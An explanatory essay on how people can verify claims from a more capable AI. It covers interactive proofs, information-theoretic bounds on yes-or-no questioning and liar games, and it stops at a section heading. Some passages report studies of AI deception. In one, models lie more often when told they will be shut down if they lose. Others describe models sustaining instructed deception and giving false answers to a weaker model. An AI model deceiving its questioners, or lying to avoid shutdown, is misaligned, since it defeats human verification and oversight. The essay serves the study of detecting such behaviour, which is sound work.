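# Trust and verification when people question an AI that knows more than they do

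## Provers, verifiers and what it means to trust an answer

Verification by questioning is a way to decide whether to accept a claim from someone who knows more. The more capable party, the prover, makes the claim and answers the other party's questions about it. The less capable party, the verifier, checks the answers and decides whether to accept the claim. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s, with abstract machines in both roles. More recently, researchers have applied the theory to artificial intelligence. The prover is then usually an AI system, which may be mistaken or dishonest, and the verifier is a person or a weaker model acting for one. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a powerful AI that writes code in a way people find hard to trust, and a weaker, trusted system that could not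 have written the code but must judge whether it meets its specification.

The situation also arises in ordinary office work. Suppose the organiser of a large conference asks a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draw up the schedule. The model returns a timetable and several pages of reasoning, concluding that no speaker or room has two sessions at once. The organiser could not have produced this argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use a conference schedule as their running example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, and point out that reading such an argument is not enough to tell the user whether to accept its claim.

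Mathematicians have met the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Less than a day later, it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These were a small share of the total, but readers on the first day had no list identifying them.

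### Two reasons for asking a question

People ask questions to learn something or to find out whether the other person knows the answer. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, treats these as different acts with different rules. A tourist who asks when Caesar crossed the Rubicon is making an inquiry, which is proper only if the tourist does not know. A teacher who asks a pupil the same question is setting an exam question, which is proper only if the teacher has access to the answer. Having access does not require knowing the answer, since a game-show host can read it off a sheet.

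The conference organiser wants to test the AI but has no correct answer to compare its answer with, which is why they turned to an AI. People in this position usually ask for an explanation instead. An explanation can teach the organiser how the pieces of the timetable fit together, but it is a poor test, because a model can often give an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

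For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in mathematics, physics or chemistry but would struggle to verify one at the level of an Indian engineering entrance examination. Participants saw an AI's answers to eight examination problems, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an explanation arguing for each answer accepted 74.0% of the right ones and 58.0% of the wrong ones.

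Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their data support a slightly weaker claim. Each group had 25 people, so every percentage rests on about a hundred verdicts. That is too few to establish that the four-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers is real, and acceptance of right answers rose more. Still, people who saw an explanation accepted well over half of the wrong answers. Feeling that they understood didn't help people judge the answers either. Another group read the model's raw step-by-step reasoning, and when they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers. Only 55.8% of their verdicts in those cases were right, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

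Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations also raised users' confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. The review *Why we believe chatbots* traces this kind of trust to habits people have from dealing with each other, such as taking coherence and politeness as signs of competence.

In experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. A source can lead the reader to a document that the model did not write, though broken links and junk pages presumably don't help, as the same researchers note. The organiser can do something similar with the original records. If the timetable lists a speaker called Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30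 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing the two entries exposes a clash, whatever the AI says. That one clash is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting the schedule is harder, because finding no clash between two entries doesn't rule out a clash between others.

### The two-coloured page

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the theory that deals with this second, harder decision in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They contrasted proofs written in a book with proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners interrupt at the crucial points. The book's author has the harder task, because the text must answer every question in advance. They asked that any method of proof make it possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one, and that the recipient be able to check a proof easily, however long the prover had to work.

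A classroom illustration, found in the slides of MIT's *Lecture 11*, needs only a sheet of paper and a coin. The verifier is colour-blind. The prover hands over the sheet and claims that it has two colours, red on the upper half and green on the lower. To the verifier it looks the same all over. They proceed as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin where the prover cannot see it. On heads the verifier leaves the sheet alone, and on tails turns it upside down.
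2. The verifier shows the sheet and asks, "Did I turn it?"
3. The prover answers, and the verifier compares the answer with the coin. If the two disagree, the verifier rejects the claim. If they agree, the verifier tosses again, and accepts once the prover has been right *k* times in a row.

One pass through these steps is a *round*: one question, its answer and any check of that answer.

If the sheet really has two colours, a prover with normal sight can see which one is on top and is right every time. If it has only one colour, the sheet looks the same whether or not the verifier has turned it. Nothing the prover sees depends on the coin, so any answer, however well reasoned, is right with probability 1/2. The tosses are independent, so a prover who sees no difference passes *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*. Each further round takes the verifier the same small effort and halves the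 chance that such a prover passes. That chance is about 3% after 5 rounds, just under 0.1% after 10, and less than one in a million after 20.

*Soundness* guarantees that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover says and however skilfully it lies. In this example, that probability is (1/2)^*k*. *Completeness* guarantees that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with at least a stated probability, which here is 1. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff remark in the later journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or even know how it works. The verifier only needs to trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

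The coin gives the verifier what the conference organiser lacked, a question whose answer the verifier can check. The verifier cannot see whether the sheet has two colours, and so cannot set an exam question about colour. But the verifier knows how the coin fell, and has designed the test so that only someone who can see two colours will reliably know it too. The verifier learns nothing about what red or green looks like. A lecture on wavelengths might have taught the verifier more, but it would have given no reason to believe that the sheet has two colours.

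A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. In *Verification in ML*, Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand (2026) stress that a verifier who rejects has merely not been convinced. A prover might give a wrong answer about a two-coloured sheet because the prover, like the verifier, is colour-blind. The probability that an accepted claim is false depends on both the soundness figure and how plausible the claim was beforehand. Someone who initially gave the claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true should think it about as likely to be true as false after ten passed rounds.

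The same design works for serious mathematics. A prover can use it to convince a verifier that two networks of points and links are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same network under different labels, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. Checking the claim by brute force would mean trying every relabelling, and a network of only twenty points has more than two quintillion.

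### Why randomness and interaction both matter

If the verifier turned the sheet on every second round, a prover who spotted the pattern could pass every time with a sheet of one colour. Arora and Barak (2007) prove a general version of this in *Computational Complexity*. If the verifier's questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can work them all out beforehand and write down the whole conversation. The verifier could check that transcript instead of asking the questions, so questioning without randomness can't establish anything that a written proof couldn't.

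Randomness without interaction fails in the page example because a prover who writes a letter before the toss cannot know how the coin will fall. The prover has to answer after the verifier has acted.

In the sheet example, the coin toss must be secret, because a prover who sees it can read off the answer. But secret coins don't make more claims provable in general, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff believed they did in 1985. Their 1989 paper reports a theorem by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that every class of claims with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each toss. These proofs need a different design, and they still depend on the prover being unable to predict the coin, because it must give its earlier answers before it sees the next toss.

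### What a written proof can establish, and what questioning adds

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. Its class NP consists of problems in which every true claim has a short written proof that a verifier can check quickly, however hard the proof was to find. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. One such claim is that a large number is the product of two primes. Finding the primes may take enormous effort, but once the prover has named them, the verifier multiplies them and compares the result with the original number.

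The class IP consists of the problems that have interactive proofs in which the verifier again works in polynomial time. The verifier need only accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, because repetition can make both errors arbitrarily unlikely. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that this class is exactly PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

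A patient questioner who can flip a coin can check the results of computations far too long for the questioner to carry out. A typical example is the claim that the first player in a game can force a win, however the opponent replies. A single winning line is easy to write down, but it covers only one sequence of replies, and a full strategy may be far too long to write or read. PSPACE contains everything in NP and, most complexity theorists believe, much more.

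The result surprised the field. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university course notes, recounts that work from 1987 had suggested interactive proofs might be little stronger than written ones. A series of results within one month, ending on 26 December 1989, settled the question. Shamir's first published version, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), used only coin flips that the prover can see.

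### Where a human verifier departs from the theory

The theorem describes an ideal exchange in which the prover has unlimited computing power. A real AI may make a true claim but be unable to answer the questions that would prove it. In practice, though, most of the problems come from the verifier.

In the theory, the verifier carries out every check exactly, but a person will sometimes misread a coin toss or compare the wrong two entries. The theory also requires claims that are true or false under a rule fixed in advance. "No speaker has two sessions at once" meets that standard, but the truth of "this is a good programme" depends on human judgement.

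A check that runs in polynomial time can still take far more steps than a person has patience for. The MIT slides include a protocol for proving that three colours suffice to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In each round, the prover hides a freshly shuffled colouring and the verifier uncovers one randomly chosen linked pair. A false claim may survive a round with probability as high as 1 − 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of links, and the protocol in the slides runs for *E*² rounds. For a network of 100 links, that makes 10,000 rounds. A verifier willing to accept a 1% risk of error would still need 459.

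Zhang and colleagues therefore give their human verifier a round budget, the largest number of rounds that person can carry out before attention or time runs out. Requests for clarification also use up rounds, although the answers do not count as evidence for the claim. If the budget runs out before the verifier has enough evidence to accept the claim, the protocol rejects it, even if it is true.

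## How much knowledge a yes-or-no answer can carry

A round budget limits how many questions a verifier can ask, so the speed of the exchange depends on how much each answer can convey. The simplest case is a prover who always tells the truth. Suppose the conference schedule has 1,024 entries, exactly one is wrong, and the AI knows which. The organiser may ask only yes-or-no questions. Checking the entries one at a time could take more than a thousand questions. Asking "Is it among the first 512?" halves the list whatever the answer, and ten such questions leave a single entry.

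No method can guarantee success in fewer questions. After *k* questions, the organiser has one of 2^*k* possible sequences of answers. If two entries would produce the same sequence, the organiser cannot tell them apart, so there must be at least as many sequences as entries. Singling out one of *N* possibilities therefore takes at least log₂ *N* questions, where log₂ *N* is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *N*. A million possibilities take 20 questions, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and a billion take 30. This quantity is measured in bits, where one bit is the information conveyed by one answer when yes and no are equally likely.

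### Lopsided questions and likely answers

Most questions convey less than a bit. If the chance of a yes is *p*, the answer carries on average

h(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits.

A yes-or-no answer gives 1 bit of information on average if the chance of a yes is even, and 0.72 bits if it is one in five. For the question "Is it entry 17?", with 1,024 equally likely entries, the average is about 0.011 bits. A yes would identify the entry and give 10 bits, but the average is low because the chance of a yes is only 1 in 1,024.

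The organiser can also save questions by knowing where errors tend to occur. Suppose the error is in one of four entries: the keynote with probability 1/2, a panel with probability 1/4, or one of two workshops with probability 1/8 each. Halving the list always takes two questions. Asking about the keynote first, then the panel, then one workshop takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. This average equals the *entropy* of the four possibilities, H, which is the sum of each probability *p* multiplied by log₂(1/*p*).

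No strategy can average fewer questions than the entropy, H. A possibility that the questioner reaches after *d* questions takes up a share 2^−*d* of all possible answer strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Reaching some possibilities in fewer questions therefore means reaching others in more, so the best strategy uses the fewest questions for the most likely possibilities. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, put the average for the best strategy between H and H + 1. The gap exists because nobody can ask a fraction of a question. If one of two possibilities is 99% likely, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but confirming it still takes one question.

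The best strategy may require awkward questions, such as "Is it entry 3, 70 or 412?", but simple ones do nearly as well. In *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016), Dagan, Filmus and colleagues proved that a questioner needs at most H + 1 questions on average, where H is the entropy in bits, using only "Does it come before entry *c*?" and "Is it entry *c*?" Their method asks about the most likely entry if its probability exceeds 0.3, and otherwise divides the ordered list as evenly as it can.

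Language models don't always ask such balanced questions. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model had exactly log₂ *N* questions to identify one of *N* documents, so it could not make up for a wasted one. With 1,024 documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell an estimated 2.4 bits short of the 10 it needed, which left about five candidates for its final guess. The estimate is based on how often the answer was yes, so some of the shortfall may come from the answering model wrongly replying no. More balanced questions also didn't always lead to more wins. Grok 4.6 won 75% of its games at 0.925 bits per question, more than GLM-5.3 won at 0.990.

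All of this assumes the questioner can list the possibilities. Someone who wants to know why a proof fails usually has no list and must think of candidate explanations before dividing them. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), models played Twenty Questions where the target could be any animal, and they needed fewer questions when they first generated possible answers and then chose a question to separate them. In the harder version in *Re-Search* (2026), a model must discover the idea behind a research paper by asking yes-or-no questions, and the early questions largely decide the outcome.

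### Ten questions from a weaker model to a stronger one

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far ten answers could improve a weaker model's work. They used two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus. The main experiment ran as follows:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a particular step is correct.
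3. Opus answers each question with yes or no and nothing else.
4. Haiku revises its solution in the light of the ten answers.

The general form of the algorithm lets Haiku ask one question at a time and revise after each answer. But in the main experiment, Haiku wrote all ten questions at once, so no question could build on an earlier answer.

One published transcript shows the method working well. The problem describes a sheet of paper with one corner folded over to the opposite side and asks for the length of the fold. Haiku had mistaken the fold for a different line in the diagram, 5 inches long. It asked whether the two lines were the same, and Opus answered no. Haiku then computed the correct length, 5√5 inches.

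The researchers used eight sets of problems and measured the *recovery rate*, the share of problems that Haiku got wrong at first and right after the exchange. The table covers problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, so that there was knowledge to transfer. Each rate is an average over three runs.

| Problem set | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers Haiku's questions | Opus writes and answers the questions | Compression ratio |
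|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% | 0.0031 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% | 0.0016 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 0.0009 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% | 0.0010 |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% | 0.0010 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 0.0006 |
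| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% | 0.0037 |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 0.0008 |

The paper's headline figures are for Opus answering Haiku's questions. Recovery ranged from 23% to 72% on the first five sets, which the researchers class as easier, and from 7% to 38% on the last three.

The compression ratio is the ten bits divided by the size of a full written answer from Opus. The average AIME answer was 1,083 tokens long, tokens being the words and word fragments that language models process. At about 16.6 bits per token, that is roughly 18,000 bits, so the ratio is about 0.0006. Rinberg and colleagues note that this is over a hundred times smaller than the ratios achieved by earlier compression with language models.

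However, the earlier methods reproduce a text word for word, while ten answers often fail to produce even the right final result. The best ratio was on AIME, where Haiku recovered only 6.9% of the problems. The count also leaves out the questions, on the grounds that a second copy of Haiku could regenerate them. For a person, thinking of ten good questions would be most of the work.

### How much of the gain came from Opus

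Haiku might improve because writing questions makes it go over its solution again. To measure this effect, Rinberg and colleagues ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no knowledge could come from Opus. On GSM8K, Haiku recovered 19.1% of the problems in the control, against 23.3% when Opus answered. On AIME it did better in the control, 10.8% against 6.9%, though with 34 problems the difference is only one or two per run.

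Pooling all eight sets gives a steadier estimate. Of 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 by answering its own questions and about 118 when the stronger model, Opus, answered them. Opus's knowledge thus accounts for roughly 11 problems, or a tenth of the recoveries. The researchers conclude that most of the gain on the easier sets comes from the process of asking. They see a larger role for Opus on the harder sets, but when Haiku wrote the questions, the gains there were only 1.5 points on MBPP and 1.4 on HLE.

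Some recoveries probably had nothing to do with the questions, because a model can give different answers to the same problem on different attempts. When Haiku retried 39 AIME problems that it had previously solved, it got 59% of them wrong. The same variation also turns wrong answers into right ones, which would raise the figures in every column.

Even the small advantage for Opus is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about what Opus could see. According to the main text, Opus had the correct answer when it replied, but according to an appendix, it worked from its own solution. In another version of the experiment, Opus definitely had to rely on its own solution, and a judge model could end the exchange early. Average recovery across the eight sets, now including problems that Opus could not solve, was 22.0% with Opus answering and 21.9% in the control.

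### The questioner as the bottleneck

The AIME result falls far short of what ten truthful yes-or-no answers allow. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Haiku could have written its ten questions in advance, each asking for one binary digit of the answer. Opus had solved all these problems, so truthful replies would have given Haiku every answer. Haiku instead asked about its own reasoning, as the protocol requires, which left most of the capacity unused.

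Halving the possible answers with each question would also let a small model find the first five decimal places of √17 when it cannot calculate them. There are 100,000 possible strings of five digits, so 17 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough. The model only needs to know how to divide up the strings, not how to find a square root. Rinberg and colleagues, however, give this as an example of a task that they think no sequence of yes-or-no questions can help with.

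Asking a hundred questions of the same kind instead of ten made little difference. Recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K but fell from 7.9% to 7.6% on HLE. Better questions helped more. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, and Haiku still produced the final solution, recovery rose from 7.9% to 13.1% on HLE and from 37.9% to 51.5% on MBPP. Across all eight sets, replacing the questioner raised the number of recovered problems from about 118 to about 141, roughly twice the gain from replacing the answerer.

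This comparison probably overstates what Haiku could gain by learning to ask better questions, because Haiku also read Opus's questions. A question such as "Did you count the case where the two roots are equal?" is a hint, whatever the answer. Haiku could not have regenerated these questions by itself, so the exchange carried more than ten bits. Still, the result fits other evidence that a weak questioner often doesn't know where its own solution went wrong, which limits what it can usefully ask even when every answer is true.

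### When an answer is false

The protocol has no step for testing whether an answer is true. Tolerating even a few false answers takes extra questions, and Haiku uses none of its ten for this. Opus gives false answers in the published transcripts even though nobody had asked it to deceive. In a GSM8K problem about a shopping bill, the food came to $5 and the other goods, with tax, to $11. Haiku asked whether the total was $16, and Opus answered no. The total was $16, and Haiku gave that as its final answer despite Opus's reply.

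One AIME problem is to count the cubic polynomials *x*³ + *ax*² + *bx* + *c* that meet a certain condition. Haiku asked whether *c* could take any of its 41 permitted values, and Opus wrongly answered no. Because *c* cancels out of the condition, all 41 values work, and the correct count is 18 × 41 = 738. Rinberg and colleagues describe both of these false answers as corrections of Haiku's mistakes.

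A false yes is harder to notice because it confirms what the questioner already thought. In an HLE problem about the shape of a mathematical space, Haiku asked whether a related surface could be continuously shrunk onto a circle. Opus answered yes, but that surface shrinks to a single point. Haiku's final answer was correct even though its argument relied on this false claim. Haiku could have caught the error in the shopping bill by adding 5 and 11, but the protocol gave it no comparable way to tell whether the yes about the surface was true.

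## What possible lies cost in extra questions

A questioner who cannot test any single answer can still compare the answers with each other, because a lie may contradict the true ones. Catching lies this way takes more questions than questioning an honest answerer. Mathematicians have worked out how many more by studying a guessing game now called the Rényi–Ulam game. The answerer thinks of a number from 1 to *N*, and the questioner has to find it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that up to *k* of the answers may be false. Alfréd Rényi described the game in 1961. Stanisław Ulam later came up with it independently and asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie.

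### One lie

Twenty true answers would be enough. To see what a possible lie adds, suppose the questioner asks *q* questions. For any given number, the answerer can produce *q* + 1 different sequences of answers: one with no lie, and one for each question on which the lie could fall. As with true answers, no two numbers can share a sequence, and only 2^*q* sequences exist, so

*N*(*q* + 1) ≤ 2^*q*.

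With a million numbers, 24 questions are too few, since the numbers need 25 million sequences and only about 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions they need 26 million, and there are about 33.6 million. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*, give a strategy that always succeeds in 25:

1. Ask for each of the number's 20 binary digits. The answers spell out one number, the front-runner. If one answer was a lie, the right number is one of the 20 that differ from the front-runner in a single digit.
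2. Ask whether the number is in a group consisting of the front-runner and 11 of those 20. A no means that the answerer has now used up the lie, either on this question or earlier. Ten candidates remain, the front-runner and the nine numbers outside the group, and four true answers can separate as many as 16.
3. A yes rules out the nine numbers outside the group, because each would require two lies. Ask about the front-runner with four of the remaining 11, then with one of those four, then alone. After a no at any stage, the questions left are enough to separate the candidates.

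The counting condition is not always sufficient. Three numbers and four questions satisfy it, since they need 15 of the 16 possible sequences, but finding one of three numbers takes five questions. Andrzej Pelc proved that the condition gives the exact number of questions needed whenever *N* is even, and that odd *N* needs a slightly stricter condition. Sixteen numbers and seven questions need 16 × 8 = 128 sequences, which is all 2^7 of those available, and the website Theorem of the Day describes a strategy that works.

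For the conference organiser looking for one faulty entry among 1,024, one possible lie raises the number of questions needed from 10 to 14. If the organiser has time for only ten questions, one possible lie cuts the longest list they can reliably search from 1,024 entries to 92.

A more obvious precaution is to ask every question twice. With 20 questions and at most one lie, at most one pair of answers can disagree, and asking that question a third time breaks the tie, so 41 questions are enough. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, prove that 41 is the best possible if the questioner may ask only for single binary digits. The 25-question strategy needs 16 fewer because each of its last five questions tests many earlier answers at once. But the questioner has to ask things like "Is it one of these twelve numbers?", which are harder for a person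 to put together and keep track of.

### Several lies

The same counting works for up to *k* lies. Each number now needs a sequence for every way of placing up to *k* lies among the *q* answers. Spencer (2003), in *Liar!*, explains in another way why the questioner fails if there are too few sequences. If the answerer chooses every answer by tossing a coin, the average number of candidates left at the end is greater than one, so some run of tosses must leave at least two.

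For a million numbers, the table compares this minimum with the number of questions needed if each of the 20 is repeated until *k* + 1 answers agree. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2023) shows that repeating questions this way turns *q* questions into at most (*k* + 1)*q* + *k*.

| Lies allowed | Minimum from counting | Repeating each question |
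|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 62 |
| 3 | 33 | 83 |

After the first lie, each further one adds about four questions to the minimum, against 21 with repetition.

Dagan and colleagues proved that when some possibilities are more likely than others, the average number of questions needed is roughly H + *k*·H₂. H is the entropy, which is the average without lies. H₂ is the sum of *p* · log₂ log₂(1/*p*) over all possibilities, where *p* is the probability of each. For a million equally likely numbers, H is about 20 and H₂ is about 4.3. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when the list is short or there are many lies.

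The H₂ term accounts for the extra questions needed to find out where the lies were. The questioner has no use for the positions of the lies, but can't avoid learning them, because knowing the number also reveals which answers were false. Locating one lie among *d* answers takes log₂ *d* bits, and identifying a possibility with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) questions.

Dagan and colleagues come close to this number using only questions of the form "Is it below *c*?". Suppose the number is 300 and the answerer falsely says that it is not below 512. The questioner then asks only about values above 512, starting with 768 if the list runs to 1,024. The true answer is now "below" every time, so the search moves down through 640 and 576 toward 512. In an ordinary search, a run of *r* identical answers has a probability of only 2^−*r*. When a suspiciously long run appears, the questioner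 goes back to the question just before it, asks that question 2*k* + 1 times and takes the majority answer. Each lie therefore wastes only the few questions in the run, plus the recheck.

### Random errors

An AI that makes honest mistakes has no fixed limit on how many it makes, so a common alternative is to assume that each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. Together, *q* answers carry at most *q* bits, and the pattern of right and wrong answers takes up about *q* × h(*p*) of them, where h(*p*) is the average information in a yes-or-no answer whose chance of a yes is *p*. That leaves 1 − h(*p*) bits per answer about the number itself.

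At a 10% error rate, h(0.1) is about 0.47, so each answer carries about 0.53 bits. Finding one number in a million takes 20 bits, which means about 38 answers at that error rate and about 106 at a 25% error rate. At 50%, the answers carry no information because they are no better than coin tosses.

These figures are rates for long exchanges, so 38 answers do not make the questioner nearly certain. In *Feedback in the non-asymptotic regime*, Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú calculated how long an exchange must be to approach the ideal rate when about 11% of answers are wrong, which means each answer can carry half a bit. Reaching 90% of that rate takes fewer than 200 answers if the length of the exchange can vary, but at least 3,100 if it is fixed in advance. A questioner should therefore stop when the evidence is strong enough rather than after a preset number of questions.

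Repetition again requires many extra questions. At a 10% error rate, someone who asks 20 questions once each gets correct answers to all of them only 12% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 57%, using 60 answers. To reach 95%, they must ask each question seven times, which takes 140 answers.

### When lies are a share of the answers

A deliberate liar can do more damage than random errors at the same rate, by lying where it hurts most. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, asked what share of lies a questioner can tolerate and still be certain of the number. The answer depends on the rules:

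- If the answerer sees all the questions before answering any, the share must be below one quarter.
- If the questioner can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, it must be below one third.
- If the limit also holds at every point in the exchange, and not just at the end, it must be below one half.

Below each threshold, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log *N*. Above it, the answerer can keep the questioner from being certain, except with some very short lists.

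The threshold is one quarter because, if there are enough possible numbers, any fixed list of questions has some two numbers whose true answers differ on only about half the questions. Where they differ, the answerer can answer half the questions as if the first number were right and half as if the second were. Whichever number is right, only about a quarter of all the answers are lies, and the questioner cannot tell which of the two numbers it is.

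A questioner who can adapt follows up on contradictions. Suppose an earlier answer placed the number in a certain range. The questioner asks whether it is in the lower half of that range and hears no, then asks about the upper half and hears no again. At least one of these three answers is a lie. Dhagat and colleagues describe a strategy in which the questioner throws out all three and returns to the previous range. Each lie can cause at most three answers to be thrown out, so if fewer than a third are lies, enough good answers remain to finish the search. For about a million numbers, 59 questions are enough if at most 10% of the answers are lies, but the strategy needs 410 if the limit is 30%.

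If a 30% limit on lies applies only to the total, someone answering 100 questions could lie in all of the first 30. A limit that applies at every point in the questioning rules this out, so the questioner can tolerate a larger share of lies. Random errors are easier still to handle. At a random error rate of 40%, about 690 answers would in principle supply the 20 bits, but no number of questions is enough if a liar can choose which 40% of the answers are false.

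Choosing each question based on earlier answers matters less when the number of lies is fixed and small. Ellis and Nyman prove in *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel* (2009) that in long games, a questioner who sends the questions in two batches can do almost as well as one who waits for every answer. The 25-question strategy sends its first 20 questions as one batch.

### Consistent lies and shared errors

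In the game, the questioner knows the maximum number of lies and understands every question perfectly, but a person questioning an AI has neither advantage. If the organiser misjudges which entries a question covers, a true answer misleads them just as a lie would, and counts toward the limit on lies.

A questioner may not be able to infer a limit on an AI's lies from its past honesty either. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), language models played the answerer. Each model chose an object from a short list, such as four fruits, and answered some questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different remaining object in each copy. A model that said no in every copy had contradicted its own choice. None of the three models did this when nothing was at stake. When the models were told they would be shut down if they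 lost, Qwen-3-235B did it in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. These are older models, but adding one sentence to the instructions took two of them from no lies to many. Each no was plausible by itself, so the contradiction was visible only when the copies were compared.

If there is no limit on how often the AI can lie, no number of questions is enough. Suppose the faulty entry in the conference schedule is number 17, and the AI answers every question as if it were number 400. Its answers are exactly what an honest AI would say if entry 400 were faulty, so no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart. Some existing models can keep up such a story. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), o1 and GPT-4o, when instructed to deceive, usually continued the deception when asked a follow-up question, though a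 Gemini model rarely did.

An honest AI with a mistaken belief can produce the same pattern. DePavia and colleagues distinguish errors that may disappear when the questioner asks again from *persistent* errors, which come back every time. If a model has persistent errors on 10% of questions, its chance of getting 20 questions all right stays at 12%, however often the questioner repeats them. Asking different, overlapping questions can expose an isolated error, but a mistaken belief may affect all the related answers in the same way.

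Repeating a question can even make the final answer less accurate. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote among repeated answers settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent answers is right only about 2% of the time. Repetition can also add little to a measurement of the model's error rate. If the correlation between attempts at the same problem is 0.1, a thousand attempts provide no more information about its accuracy than ten independent ones.

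*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often the answers a model repeats are wrong. On 77% of graduate-level science questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Some of the answer keys may be faulty, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, but in a smaller test with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as model size increased, while errors that a model repeated every time did not.

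Asking a different model helps to the extent that its errors differ, which is also the condition for success in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Errors overlapped more in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is higher partly because it excludes models that answered correctly. Still, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Adding more models may not fix this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when models tend to err on the same cases, the error rate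 of even a very large committee doesn't fall below a certain level.

A small number of extra questions can correct for a few scattered errors, but the questioner cannot tell from the answers alone whether the errors are few or scattered. The questioner also needs some information that does not come from the AI. If the AI insists that entry 400 is the faulty one, the organiser can compare that entry with the speaker's original booking. If they match, the AI's story is false, which a thousand more questions to the AI might not have revealed.

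## Adding up passed checks until a claim can be accepted

To accept a schedule, the organiser needs many comparisons with the original records and a rule for deciding how many are enough. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, an *evidence value* grows with every passed check. The verifier chooses a level in advance and accepts the claim once the value reaches it.

The worked example is a small conference with ten sessions. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, which gives 10 requirements. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions must pass one test for a clash of speakers and one for a clash of rooms, which gives 90 more. The AI claims that its schedule meets all 100.

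### The protocol step by step

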